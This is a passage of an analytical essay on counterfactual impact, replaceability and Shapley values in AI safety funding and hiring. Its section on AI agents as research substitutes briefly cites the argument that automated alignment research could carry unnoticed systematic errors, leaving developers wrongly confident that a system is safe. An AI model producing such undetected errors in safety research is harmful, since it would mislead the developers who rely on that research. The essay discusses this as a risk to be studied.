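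Smaller funders mainly offer speed and small grants. Longterm Wiki reports that Manifund, which gives individual experts a budget to distribute, can deliver money within a week, usually in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Coefficient Giving takes two to four months. The Long-Term Future Fund supports researchers whose projects may not yet justify a full review by Coefficient Giving. The value of such grants often depends on when the larger funder would have paid. If it would have supported a researcher three months later, the small grant is worth three months of work plus whatever the larger funder does with the money it saves.

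A small grant may also attract money from the larger funder. Longterm Wiki lists $9,000 from two Manifund grantmakers for a review of AI safety research, which led to another $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy's alternative was 90 percent as good, each dollar of the first $9,000 had an impact of 1 + (5,000/9,000) × 0.1, or about 1.06. The gain is small because, on that assumption, the extra $5,000 would have done almost as much good anyway.

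Funders with different names can be closely connected. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money has historically come from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving sets its contribution based on how much the fund still needs, a new donor's gift to the fund may displace Coefficient Giving's money, even if the gift doesn't pay for any project that Coefficient Giving reviewed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, accounts for displacement among its own evaluators. In its "S-process", several recommenders each estimate how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. A program uses these estimates to simulate how the recommenders would divide the money, given what each applicant has already received. Suppose two recommenders each have $100,000 and both rank the same laboratory first. Once the first recommender has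 funded it, the second may value another $100,000 for the laboratory at 3 and $100,000 for a different group at 5, so the second recommender's money goes to that group. Neither recommender gains by waiting for the other to pay. An applicant can also get money when only one recommender strongly supports it, which averaging all the scores might prevent. But the process doesn't show what Coefficient Giving will do, so the recommenders still have to guess that part of p.

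New money will change both p and r. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects much more giving from Good Ventures and others, though it warns that this depends on "extremely volatile assets". Partly because it expects more giving, it halved the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of global health grants. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 could have a similar effect in AI safety, since shareholders can more easily sell listed shares and give away the proceeds.

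Suppose a safety project is twice as good as the large funders' next-best grant, so r is 0.5, and p is 0.6. If new money halves the value of their next-best grant and raises p to 0.8, a small funder's impact per dollar falls from 0.7 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. This is a reason to look for projects the new donors are unlikely to find or support, but not to stop giving, because the small funder's other options may have become less valuable too. If the new money is certain to arrive but will take a year, funding the project now may still be worthwhile because it can start a year sooner.

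Displacement matters less when a large funder moves money between causes until the next dollar does equal good in each. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving describes setting its GiveWell funding this way. GiveWell had raised $307 million from other sources in 2024, against a projection of $421 million, and the shortfall made GiveWell's best unfunded projects more attractive to Coefficient Giving. By the same reasoning, extra gifts to GiveWell would make Coefficient Giving send less. But for a project that only just deserves funding, the freed money would do about as much good elsewhere, so r would be close to 1. A donor who rates Coefficient Giving's other grants lower than Coefficient Giving does should use a lower r.

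None of these AI safety figures includes a measured p. A funder could estimate it by listing the applications it narrowly rejected two years ago and finding out which projects went ahead, who paid and how late the money came. As with AMF's five distributions, the rejected projects might be less attractive to other funders than the ones it accepted, so the estimate would probably be too low. But with fifty cases, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 40 for AMF's five.

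## How replaceable an individual researcher is

Researchers can displace one another, as funders can. If someone turns down a research job, the employer will often hire somebody else, so the world loses only part of the work the first person would have done. A researcher's *replaceability* is how much of their work someone else would have done without them.

### The value of taking a job

Suppose a safety laboratory offers a job to Nadia, who would do work worth 100 a year there. The next candidate, Omar, would do work worth 80 in the same job. If Nadia accepts, Omar joins a university group and does work worth 50. If she declines, she does independent research worth 30.

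| | Nadia accepts | Nadia declines |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the laboratory | 100 | 80 |
| Omar's work at the university | 50 | – |
| Nadia's independent research | – | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 110 |

Her counterfactual impact is the difference between the two totals:

Impact = (value of the person hired − value of the next candidate) + value of what the next candidate does instead − value of one's own best alternative

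This gives (100 − 80) + 50 − 30 = 40. If Omar were as good at the job as Nadia, the first difference would be zero, but her impact would still be 50 − 30 = 20, because his alternative work is more useful than hers.

Omar may displace someone at the university too. If that person would have done work worth 35 there and now takes a job worth 5, Omar's move adds only 50 − 35 + 5 = 20, and Nadia's impact falls to 10. The same adjustment applies to Nadia's own alternative if, for example, she would fund her independent research with a grant that another researcher would otherwise get.

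The employer might also leave the post empty. Omar would then work at the university whatever Nadia did, so her impact would be 100 − 30 = 70. If there is a 40 percent chance of this and we ignore the further displacement at the university, her expected impact is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52. Some organisations accept everyone who meets a fixed standard, so nobody they accept takes anyone else's place. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a commenter from ML4Good describes a course that takes 15 of 100 applicants because only 15 are good enough, and would have taken 25 if 25 had been good enough.

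The value of Omar's other work depends on whose priorities we use. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a contested post may mainly advance the priorities of the people they displace. If Omar would move to a cause that Nadia values at 10, rather than one she values at 50, Nadia's impact by her own standards falls from 40 to 0.

### Seven applicants for one post

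*Shapley values* considers a simpler case, in which seven equally good applicants compete for one post. Whoever gets it will produce 100 units of value, and the others will be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is 0, because if they hadn't applied, someone else would have taken the post and produced the same 100. The organisation's counterfactual impact is 100, because without the post all seven would be idle.

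To find the Shapley values with n applicants, we count the organisation and each applicant as players. A coalition is worth 100 if it contains the organisation and at least one applicant, and 0 otherwise. The organisation therefore adds 100 unless it comes first, which happens in one in n + 1 orders, so its Shapley value is 100n/(n + 1).

An applicant adds 100 only by coming second, after the organisation. The chance of this is 1/(n + 1) × 1/n, so each applicant's Shapley value is 100/(n(n + 1)).

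| Applicants | Organisation's Shapley value | Each applicant's Shapley value | Each applicant's counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

Sempere's published figures for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38, are those for six. Sempere also guesses, without proof, that the organisation's share with n applicants is (n − 1)/n. This formula would give the organisation nothing when there is one applicant, but Sempere's post gives it half in that case. The formula is correct if n includes the organisation.

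If the other six are certain to apply, someone deciding whether to apply should count her counterfactual impact as zero. If she could do something worth 1 instead, she should do that, even though her Shapley value is 1.8. The 1.8 isn't credit for doing the work either, since the six who stay idle get the same value as the person hired.

As with the vaccine teams, however, the other six may hold back. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of applying, the chance that none applies is 1 in 64, and a seventh applicant's expected impact is about 1.6.

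The zero also depends on the applicants being equally good. Suppose instead that each would produce some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and that the organisation can tell who is best. The best of six applicants produces 85.7 on average and the best of seven produces 87.5, so the expected counterfactual impact of a seventh applicant is 1.8. This happens to equal the Shapley value in the table. It is the applicant's one in seven chance of being the best, multiplied by the best applicant's average lead of 12.5 over the runner-up. For someone who already has the offer, the expected counterfactual impact is the full 12.5.

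Real employers are worse at identifying the best candidate, so the hire's expected lead over the runner-up is smaller. If hiring scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above the runner-up will perform only half a standard deviation better on average. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

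### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In its early years, 80,000 Hours used the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Somebody else would probably have taken the job, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives. The argument also supported earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A replacement might do the job equally well, but would be unlikely to give away 30 percent of their income.

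Benjamin Todd gave the argument much less weight in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It shows that a person's impact is smaller than the work they do directly, but not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. Todd gave three reasons why the reduction may be modest:

- The employer may be unable to fill the post at the same salary.
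- The person with the offer is the top candidate and may be much better than the next one.
- The displaced candidate can go and do useful work elsewhere.

All three reasons fit the job formula. 80,000 Hours had sometimes told people to compare themselves only with whoever would have taken the job instead, and had suggested that people's direct impact was typically close to zero. By this method, Nadia would calculate her impact in the job as 20. If she then compared that with the 30 from her independent research, she would turn down a job in which her impact is 40.

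People had also used replaceability to excuse harmful jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the harm anyway. Todd replied that half of a large harm is still a large harm, and that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid shooting a person even if a hitman is about to shoot them. Harmful work may also damage the worker's character and reputation, or encourage others to do harmful work.

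Todd apologised because the earlier advice might have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. The new advice was to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or to focus on the organisation's impact, the skills and connections you would gain, and how well you fit the role. Considering fit is partly a substitute for estimating how much better you would be than the next candidate, since someone unusually well suited to a job is hard to replace.

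Todd offered no data on how often posts stay empty or how large the gap between candidates is, and both probably depend on seniority. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence collected in April 2026, describes senior talent as scarce but warns that many sources are outdated or unreliable. Competition for junior posts is growing. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. A laboratory that loses its first choice for a junior post will therefore probably find a good substitute, while one that loses a senior mentor may not.

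### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths come close to an experiment that removes researchers from science at random. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' coauthors with similar researchers whose own eminent coauthors were still alive, and weighted each paper by how often its journal is cited.

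The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and showed no sign of recovering. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so if they all normally published the same amount, the combined loss equals the output of two to four of them. An evaluator who compared only the star's own papers with a replacement's would miss this loss.

Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost 12.2 percent, while those at the star's own institution lost no more than the others. The decline was larger when the star had been highly cited, but not when the star had been especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas rather than access to money, though they could not rule out other kinds of help, such as influence with journal editors. They also expect the death of a less distinguished coauthor to have a smaller effect.

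A study of coauthors can't show whether other people fill the gap a researcher leaves. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019) looked at whole subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists, some of whom died after a long illness. They took the papers that each star had published as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before death, and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic by any author. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. The results exclude the stars' own papers.

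| Authors | Change in number of papers after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Former coauthors of the star | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% |

Former coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the papers before the death, so a modest rise among everyone else was enough to fully offset their decline within five years. The overall rise is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval of about −1 to +11 percent), but a large, lasting fall in the number of papers looks unlikely.

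The new papers differed from the ones they replaced. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers cited more recent work and mostly didn't build on the star's. Among authors who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise.

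Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Direct obstruction is less likely, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a panel that judges grant applications, and only three had edited a journal. If deterrence is the cause, an evaluator estimating a star's impact on the subfield should subtract the work that the deterred outsiders would have done there.

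The 5.2 percent isn't a net gain for science, because the newcomers would otherwise have worked on something else, and the study doesn't measure what those other topics lost. The stars died at an average age of 61, so the study measures the effect of losing the last part of a career rather than all of it. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

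### What fellows would otherwise have done

For people at the start of their careers, most of the evidence comes from asking them. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and asked them at the start what they would most likely be doing if the programme didn't exist. The most common answers were:

| Alternative | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
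| A job at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Without the programme, 37 percent of respondents expected to do alignment research anyway, assuming nobody chose both kinds of it. The programme could still improve their work or bring it forward, but it didn't add them to the field that winter. The answers also depend on whether we assume other programmes exist. One fellow would have joined another fellowship called Astra, or done doctoral research if Astra hadn't existed either.

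In the same report, 74 percent of the mentors who answered said that mentoring took time from their projects outside the programme. An estimate of what MATS adds should subtract the value of that lost research, which may be large if senior researchers are as scarce as the hiring review suggests.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of these, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to use because it combines two different answers. If they all meant a 25 percent chance, MATS would be responsible for about a fifth of the publications, but if they all meant 75 percent, the share would be almost three fifths. The answers about time are more precise. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months.

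The same survey found that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that these motivated people were the most likely to end up in alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but willingness to attend unpaid is weak evidence for it. MATS also provides mentors, housing and an office, and a person may want these badly because they can't get them elsewhere.

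Participants can't easily judge what would have happened without a programme, and those who did well are more likely to answer a survey. Even accurate answers wouldn't show whether someone equally good would have filled their jobs. Thomas-Walters notes in the audit that a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose 100 fellows find jobs, half of them would not otherwise have entered the field, and half of that group take posts that would have stayed empty. The programme has then added 25 researchers, although the other 75 placements may still have value if they happened sooner or gave employers better staff.

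None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published evidence on whether someone else would have filled the jobs. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close, 80,000 Hours, which reports that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

Thomas-Walters proposes testing whether fellows would have entered the field anyway by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in how many work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later would probably be due to the programme. Programmes already have the application scores, and much of the career information is public. Most would have to pool their results, because a single cohort is too small to detect a modest effect.

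The commenter from ML4Good objected that the top three participants on a course may have more impact than the other twelve combined, and that this comparison would leave them out. Replying to a similar concern from another commenter, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach an AI safety job without the programme. Nobody has tested which effect is larger. The comparison would still help a funder decide whether to pay for extra places, since those would go to people near the cutoff. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so there should be plenty of narrowly rejected applicants to study.

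### When the next candidate is an AI agent

For some research tasks, the next candidate may now be an AI system. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared AI agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to design a training method that would reduce a known failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small language model. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the same problems, testing one method after another with about 30 minutes of training for each.

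The researchers submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures in the study. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, not counting training computers, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

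The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. But the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that started from a human idea. For this kind of task, a researcher who only proposes another method is easy to replace.

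The people who make the task possible are harder to replace. Chen and colleagues had to choose the failures and assemble several benchmarks for each one, and methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark didn't work well beyond it. The agents also relied on earlier research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were variations on a published approach, and removing the literature review reduced the score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement, though this test compared only one run with the review and one without.

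The applicant formula shows how this affects Shapley values. Suppose only one group can build a good benchmark, but seven independent sources, human or AI, could each supply an equally good method. The benchmark group takes the organisation's place and gets 87.5, while each source of methods gets 1.8.

Agents may be much worse substitutes when no benchmark can check their work. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. Even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that their next system is safe.

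That is an argument rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with Baig and colleagues' finding that models agreed weakly with researchers when choosing between safety proposals. Chen and colleagues also warn that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

A researcher can apply the job formula to each part of a job. Suppose Nadia's work is worth 100, with 50 from proposing methods for known failures and 50 from finding failures that nobody has measured. If she declines the job, agents can do the first part equally well, and Omar can provide 40 of the 50 from the second. The laboratory then loses 10, compared with 20 before the agents were available. If Omar can't do the second part at all, the laboratory loses 50. If agents can't do a task yet but soon will, her impact on it is mainly that it gets done earlier, and this impact shrinks as the date when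 agents are expected to be able to do it gets closer.

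## Choosing the next grant or job: marginal impact or Shapley share

Nadia could estimate the impact of taking the laboratory job because she could predict how Omar would respond. Choosing is harder when several people are undecided and each is trying to predict what the others will do. Sempere recommends comparing Shapley values in such cases, while critics such as Toby Ord think counterfactual impact is often the better guide.

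### The case for choosing by shares

In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each, project P needs both donations, while Q and R need only one each. The total value depends on both choices:

| | Bob funds P | Bob funds R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds Q | 10 | 20 |

If each donor expects the other to fund P, both will fund it, and they end up with 15 instead of 20.

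*Shapley values* recommends that they compare shares instead. Each donor's share of P is 7.5, while a donor who funds Q or R gets credit for the full 10. Both therefore leave P, whatever each expects the other to do, and the total is 20.

Sempere also gives a version with twenty people. Each can either join a project worth 100 that needs all twenty of them or do a separate project worth 10. If everyone joins, each person can claim an impact of 100, so people who choose by the impact they can claim all join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who choose by Shapley share work separately and produce 200 in total.

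Careful counterfactual estimates lead people to the worse result only if they are fairly sure that the others will choose it too. If Bob funds P with probability q, the expected total is 15q + 10(1 − q) if Alice chooses P and 10q + 20(1 − q) if she chooses Q, so P is better only if q is above two thirds. In the twenty-person case, joining is better only if there is more than a 10 percent chance that all nineteen others join. If they decide independently, each must be at least 89 percent likely to join. People can be that confident when a joint project is already customary, and then nobody can improve the result by being the only one to leave.

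The argument for shares is stronger when the joint result is harmful. In Sempere's example of ten people who might each release GPT-2, suppose the first release does 10 million units of harm and somebody offers each person a reward worth 500,000 units. Anyone who is sure that another person will release the model does no extra harm by accepting. If all ten accept for this reason, they gain 5 million units and cause 10 million units of harm. Someone who counts a tenth of the harm as their own refuses, because their share of 1 million is more than the reward of 500,000. But if the other nine will release the model whatever happens, refusing prevents no harm and loses the reward.

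### The claim that shares maximise the total

Sempere makes a more general claim, that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together get the most value per dollar. The informal proof has three steps:

1. Treat each dollar as a separate player.
2. Fund the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar first, then work down the list. This maximises the total.
3. Because the Shapley value doesn't depend on who acts first, donors with larger budgets will distribute their money in the same way.

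The second step is wrong for projects with diminishing returns. If a project's dollars are interchangeable, each dollar's Shapley value is the project's average value per dollar. The best allocation depends on what the last dollar adds, which is less than the average when returns diminish. Sempere says in a note that considering marginal cost-effectiveness doesn't change the conclusion, but doesn't argue for this.

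Crisford illustrates the problem with an example in the discussion of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Each of three teams can pay 2 for an independent 50 percent chance of achieving a result worth 8. A second or third success adds no further value.

| Teams that try | Expected value before costs | Total cost | Net value | Added by the last team | Each team's share |
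|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |

The shares come from Grilo's formula. If N identical teams each have a chance p of achieving a result worth V at a cost of c, each team's Shapley value is V × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/N − c. The last team adds only V × p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ − c. Every share in the table is positive, so all three teams join if they base the decision on their shares. The third team gains 1/3 by joining, but the other two each lose 2/3 as a result.

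Grilo replied that teams should compare their Shapley value per unit of cost with what they could get elsewhere. With three teams, each team's share before costs is 7/3, and dividing by the cost of 2 gives 7/6, or about 1.17. Grilo thought this was "apparently not very high", but had few other Shapley estimates to compare it with.

Comparing cost-effectiveness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each team could instead spend its 2 on a separate project worth 2, for a return of 1 per unit of cost. The Shapley return of 1.17 is higher, so all three teams work on the shared result and produce 7. If one of them did its separate project instead, the total would be 6 + 2 = 8. The third team adds only 1 to the shared result at a cost of 2, so its true return is 0.5. Teams that follow Grilo's rule will wrongly reject any alternative with a return between 0.5 and 1.17. Each team spends its whole budget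 either way, so this is a counterexample to Sempere's claim even with fixed budgets.

Job applicants can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, each of the seven applicants might be able to do other work worth 1. If they compared that with their Shapley shares of 1.8, all seven would apply, and the total value would be 100. If only one applied and the other six did their other work, the total would be 106.

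A different formula for the shares wouldn't fix this. *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (Marden and Wierman) proves that no rule whose shares sum to the total can guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own choice. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) explains that the best outcome is always an equilibrium if everyone maximises their marginal contribution instead. In the three-team case, the third team then has no reason to join once two are trying.

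However, there may also be worse equilibria. In Alice and Bob's case, one equilibrium is worth 20 and another is worth 15, and donors who maximise their marginal contributions can get stuck at 15. Comparing Shapley shares instead moves them out of the worse equilibrium, but it can also lead people away from the best outcome, as it does in the example with three teams.

A funder who pays people according to their contributions faces a similar choice. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget among contributors who each know their own costs and decide whether to take part. They assume that each extra contributor adds less as the group grows. If payments are proportional to Shapley values, there may be no stable group, because somebody always wants to join or leave. A stable group always exists if payments depend on marginal contributions,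 and when each person's cost is a small part of the budget, every stable group achieves at least about half of the best possible value. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for both rules when participants keep adjusting their choices over many rounds, so the advantage of paying by marginal contribution is mainly stability.

### When Bob has already paid

Ord objects to choosing by shares using a modified example in which Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can complete P, for a total of 15, or fund Q, for a total of 10. If she compares her 7.5 share of P with the full 10 from Q, she will fund Q, and the total will be 5 lower than if she had completed P.

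If we treat Bob's payment as part of the background, as Ord suggests, Alice is the only player, and her Shapley value for completing P is 15. Ord describes this as a hybrid of the two methods, which uses Shapley values only for decisions that are still open.

A decision can be settled before anyone acts on it. In Ord's second case, Bob hasn't paid yet, but he loves P and will give to it for family reasons. Alice should fund P here too, because nothing she does will change his mind.

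If another donor is almost certain to fund a project, it is usually better to give elsewhere. Suppose a donor has $5,000 to give to one of two projects. The first saves 3 lives, can't use more than $5,000, and has a 99.9 percent chance of getting the money from another donor. The second saves 1 life, and nobody else will fund it. If both donors count as possible funders of the first project, each has a Shapley share of 1.5 lives, which is more than the 1 life from funding the second. But if the other donor's money would otherwise go unused, giving to the first project saves only 0.003 extra lives on average. On that assumption, the second project is better as long as the other donor's chance of paying is above two thirds. If the other donor would instead spend the money elsewhere, any good it does there adds to the impact of giving to the first project.

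A very cautious donor might still prefer the first project, because it guarantees that three people live, whereas choosing the second leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that only one does. That preference would come from risk aversion, not from the 1.5.

If donors compare Shapley shares, their choice can also depend on how many players we count their partners as, even when those partners have already decided what to do. In an invented example from *Shapley values*, an Indian state spends $60 million vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000, or $0.20 per extra vaccination. If we count the government as one player, the charity gets half the credit for the extra vaccinations, so it spends $0.40 for each one credited to it. If we count the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh of the credit and the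 figure rises to $2.20. A donor with another project that costs $1 per vaccination and needs no partners would choose the reminders in the first case and the other project in the second. But if the government's programme is going ahead anyway, the reminders are cheaper than the other project in both cases.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes a similar point about paying $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered. If only people can get credit, a donor who pays a human courier gets half as much credit as one who pays a robot. The patient benefits equally either way, so the donor has no reason to prefer the robot.

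### The rescue missions

Parfit used two rescue missions to argue against choosing by shares of credit. In both, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers work together. In the first, five rescuers are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five join, each gets an equal share of 20 lives. If that rescuer compares shares, he will join because 20 is more than 10, and the ten will die even though the other four could have saved the hundred without him.

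In the second mission, only four people are available, and one of them could instead save fifty others alone. Her equal share of the hundred lives saved by the joint rescue is 25, so if she compares shares, she leaves to save the fifty. The hundred then die, and 50 people are saved instead of 100.

Parfit shows that two corrections to the shares would give the right answers. In the first mission, the fifth rescuer reduces each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20. Subtracting this from her own share of 20 leaves zero, so she should save the ten. In the second mission, she raises each of the other three shares from 0 to 25, a total gain of 75. Adding this to her own share of 25 gives 100, so she should stay. The corrected share always equals her counterfactual impact, because her share plus the changes in everyone else's is the change in the total.

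Sempere claims that Shapley values already solve both cases. The calculation includes what the rescuer could do in groups too small for the joint rescue. For the first mission, her contribution depends on when she arrives among the five:

| Place in the order | She leaves to save the ten | She stays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 |
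| Fifth | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28 | 26 |

If fewer than three people arrive before her, the group can't carry out the joint rescue, so she saves the ten. If she arrives fourth, she makes the joint rescue possible. Only the last row depends on her actual choice. She should leave, because 28 is more than 26.

In the second mission, she should stay. Her Shapley value is 62.5 if she stays, as calculated earlier. If she leaves, it is 50, because she then adds 50 wherever she comes in the order.

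*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* considers a variation in which the four rescuers could save 100 people together or 50 each alone, for a total of 200. The post argues that counterfactual reasoning still works. If one rescuer leaves, the others will presumably leave too, because the joint rescue can't succeed without her, so she is choosing between saving 100 people and 200. If the others will stay whatever she does, she should stay too, because leaving would reduce the number saved from 100 to 50. (The post mistakenly gives these last two figures as 200 and 100.) If her choice won't affect the others and she doesn't know whether they will all stay or all leave, she should stay only if the chance that they stay is above 50 percent.

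### Why commentators disagree

Crisford says that following Shapley values would leave people worse off in the rescue missions, while Sempere says that Shapley values solve them. Both can be right, because they calculate different things. Crisford means the kind of share used in the Alice and Bob case, where each person divides up the credit for each project and picks the project that gives them the largest share. In the rescue calculation, Sempere holds fixed what every smaller group could achieve and changes only what all the players achieve together.

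The value of the full group has a weight of 1/n in each player's Shapley value, where n is the number of players. In Sempere's calculation, a player's Shapley values for two options therefore differ by the difference in the total divided by n. This is 10/5 = 2 in the first mission and 50/4 = 12.5 in the second. If the other people's choices are fixed, this method must rank the options in the same order as counterfactual impact.

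A commenter replied to Ord that nothing in the Shapley approach requires Alice to treat Bob's payment as undecided. If he has paid, Alice could produce 10 without him, while his payment is worth nothing without her. Her Shapley value is then (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5 if she completes P and 10 if she funds Q, so she completes P. By the same method, the third team stays out of the shared project, because joining would lower its Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/3.

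But for Alice and Bob, the full calculation doesn't solve the problem that made shares attractive. Suppose Bob hasn't paid and Alice expects him to fund P. Each of them could produce 10 alone. Her Shapley value is 7.5 if she funds P and 5 if she funds Q, so she funds P and they end up with 15.

| Situation | Choice from comparing project shares | Choice from the full calculation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
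| Alice expects Bob to fund P, but could persuade him to switch | Q | P | Q, with Bob switching too |
| Bob has already paid for P | Q | P | P |
| Two teams are trying and a third is deciding | Join | Stay out | Stay out |
| First rescue mission | Join | Leave | Leave |
| Second rescue mission | Leave | Stay | Stay |

Grilo argued that Shapley values won't mislead people who count the live agents correctly, but comparing shares fails in the three-team case even with the correct count of three. Grilo also objected, correctly, that the number of live agents is a fact about the situation, not a choice. But as Crisford pointed out, teams with the same goal can still choose how many of them will try.

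Some of the disagreement is about what the figures are for. The philosopher Leif Wenar asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child's life when the child's mother and the inventors of bed nets also contributed. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* answers with Parfit's cases, and a commenter replies that Wenar was dividing credit, not proposing a rule for decisions. This is a fair defence of Wenar, but it doesn't apply to Sempere's first post, which recommended that people optimise for Shapley value.

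### The reply from decision theory

Sempere replied to Ord that their real disagreement was about decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, so an Alice who follows it treats Bob's past payment as fixed. Sempere prefers updateless, functional and timeless theories, which roughly recommend the policy that gives the best results when others may already have predicted it and responded.

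Sempere worries that Bob could exploit a donor who always takes his commitments as given. Suppose Bob prefers P for family reasons and knows that Alice will complete it. He pays first, and the total is 15. If he knew that she would refuse, he might fund R instead, and the total would be 20. If he paid for P anyway, her refusal would leave only 10. Refusing is therefore a better policy than always completing P if it has more than a 50 percent chance of changing Bob's choice.

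Someone who accepts causal decision theory can agree with most of this. If Alice announces her policy before Bob pays, the announcement may cause him to choose R. She can also influence what he does next year by refusing this year. She loses 5 now and gains 5 in every later year in which they coordinate. Manheim points out that large funders deal with the same partners repeatedly. That is therefore a reason to include future reactions in the estimate, and it doesn't require a new decision theory.

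The theories differ when Bob has already paid and will never deal with Alice again, and nobody else will hear what she does. Causal decision theory recommends completing P. On Sempere's view, Alice may have reason to refuse if Bob chose by predicting her policy. Sempere admits that this view has counterintuitive results in other cases, and suggests that each side decide which people count as live. A causal decision theorist would include only people whom the choice can affect, while Sempere might include some who have already decided.

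The argument for refusing depends on totals of 20, 15 and 10, and on the chance that Bob predicted the refusal. Neither side needs to compare Shapley shares.

### What each person should do and what the group should do

Philosophers had already studied situations like Alice and Bob's. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts from two attractive requirements, that each person should do the best they can in their circumstances and that each group should do the best it can together. When both donors fund P, they meet the first requirement but not the second.

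Regan wanted an "adaptable" theory, one whose followers always produce the best result they can as a group, however many of them there are and whatever everyone else does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) explains why familiar theories fail this test. If Alice does what would be best for everyone to do, she funds Q even after Bob has paid for P. Choosing by project shares has the same defect.

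Regan's own rule is that each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it will do. If Bob is willing to cooperate, the plan is Q and R. If he has committed to P, Alice plans alone and completes P.

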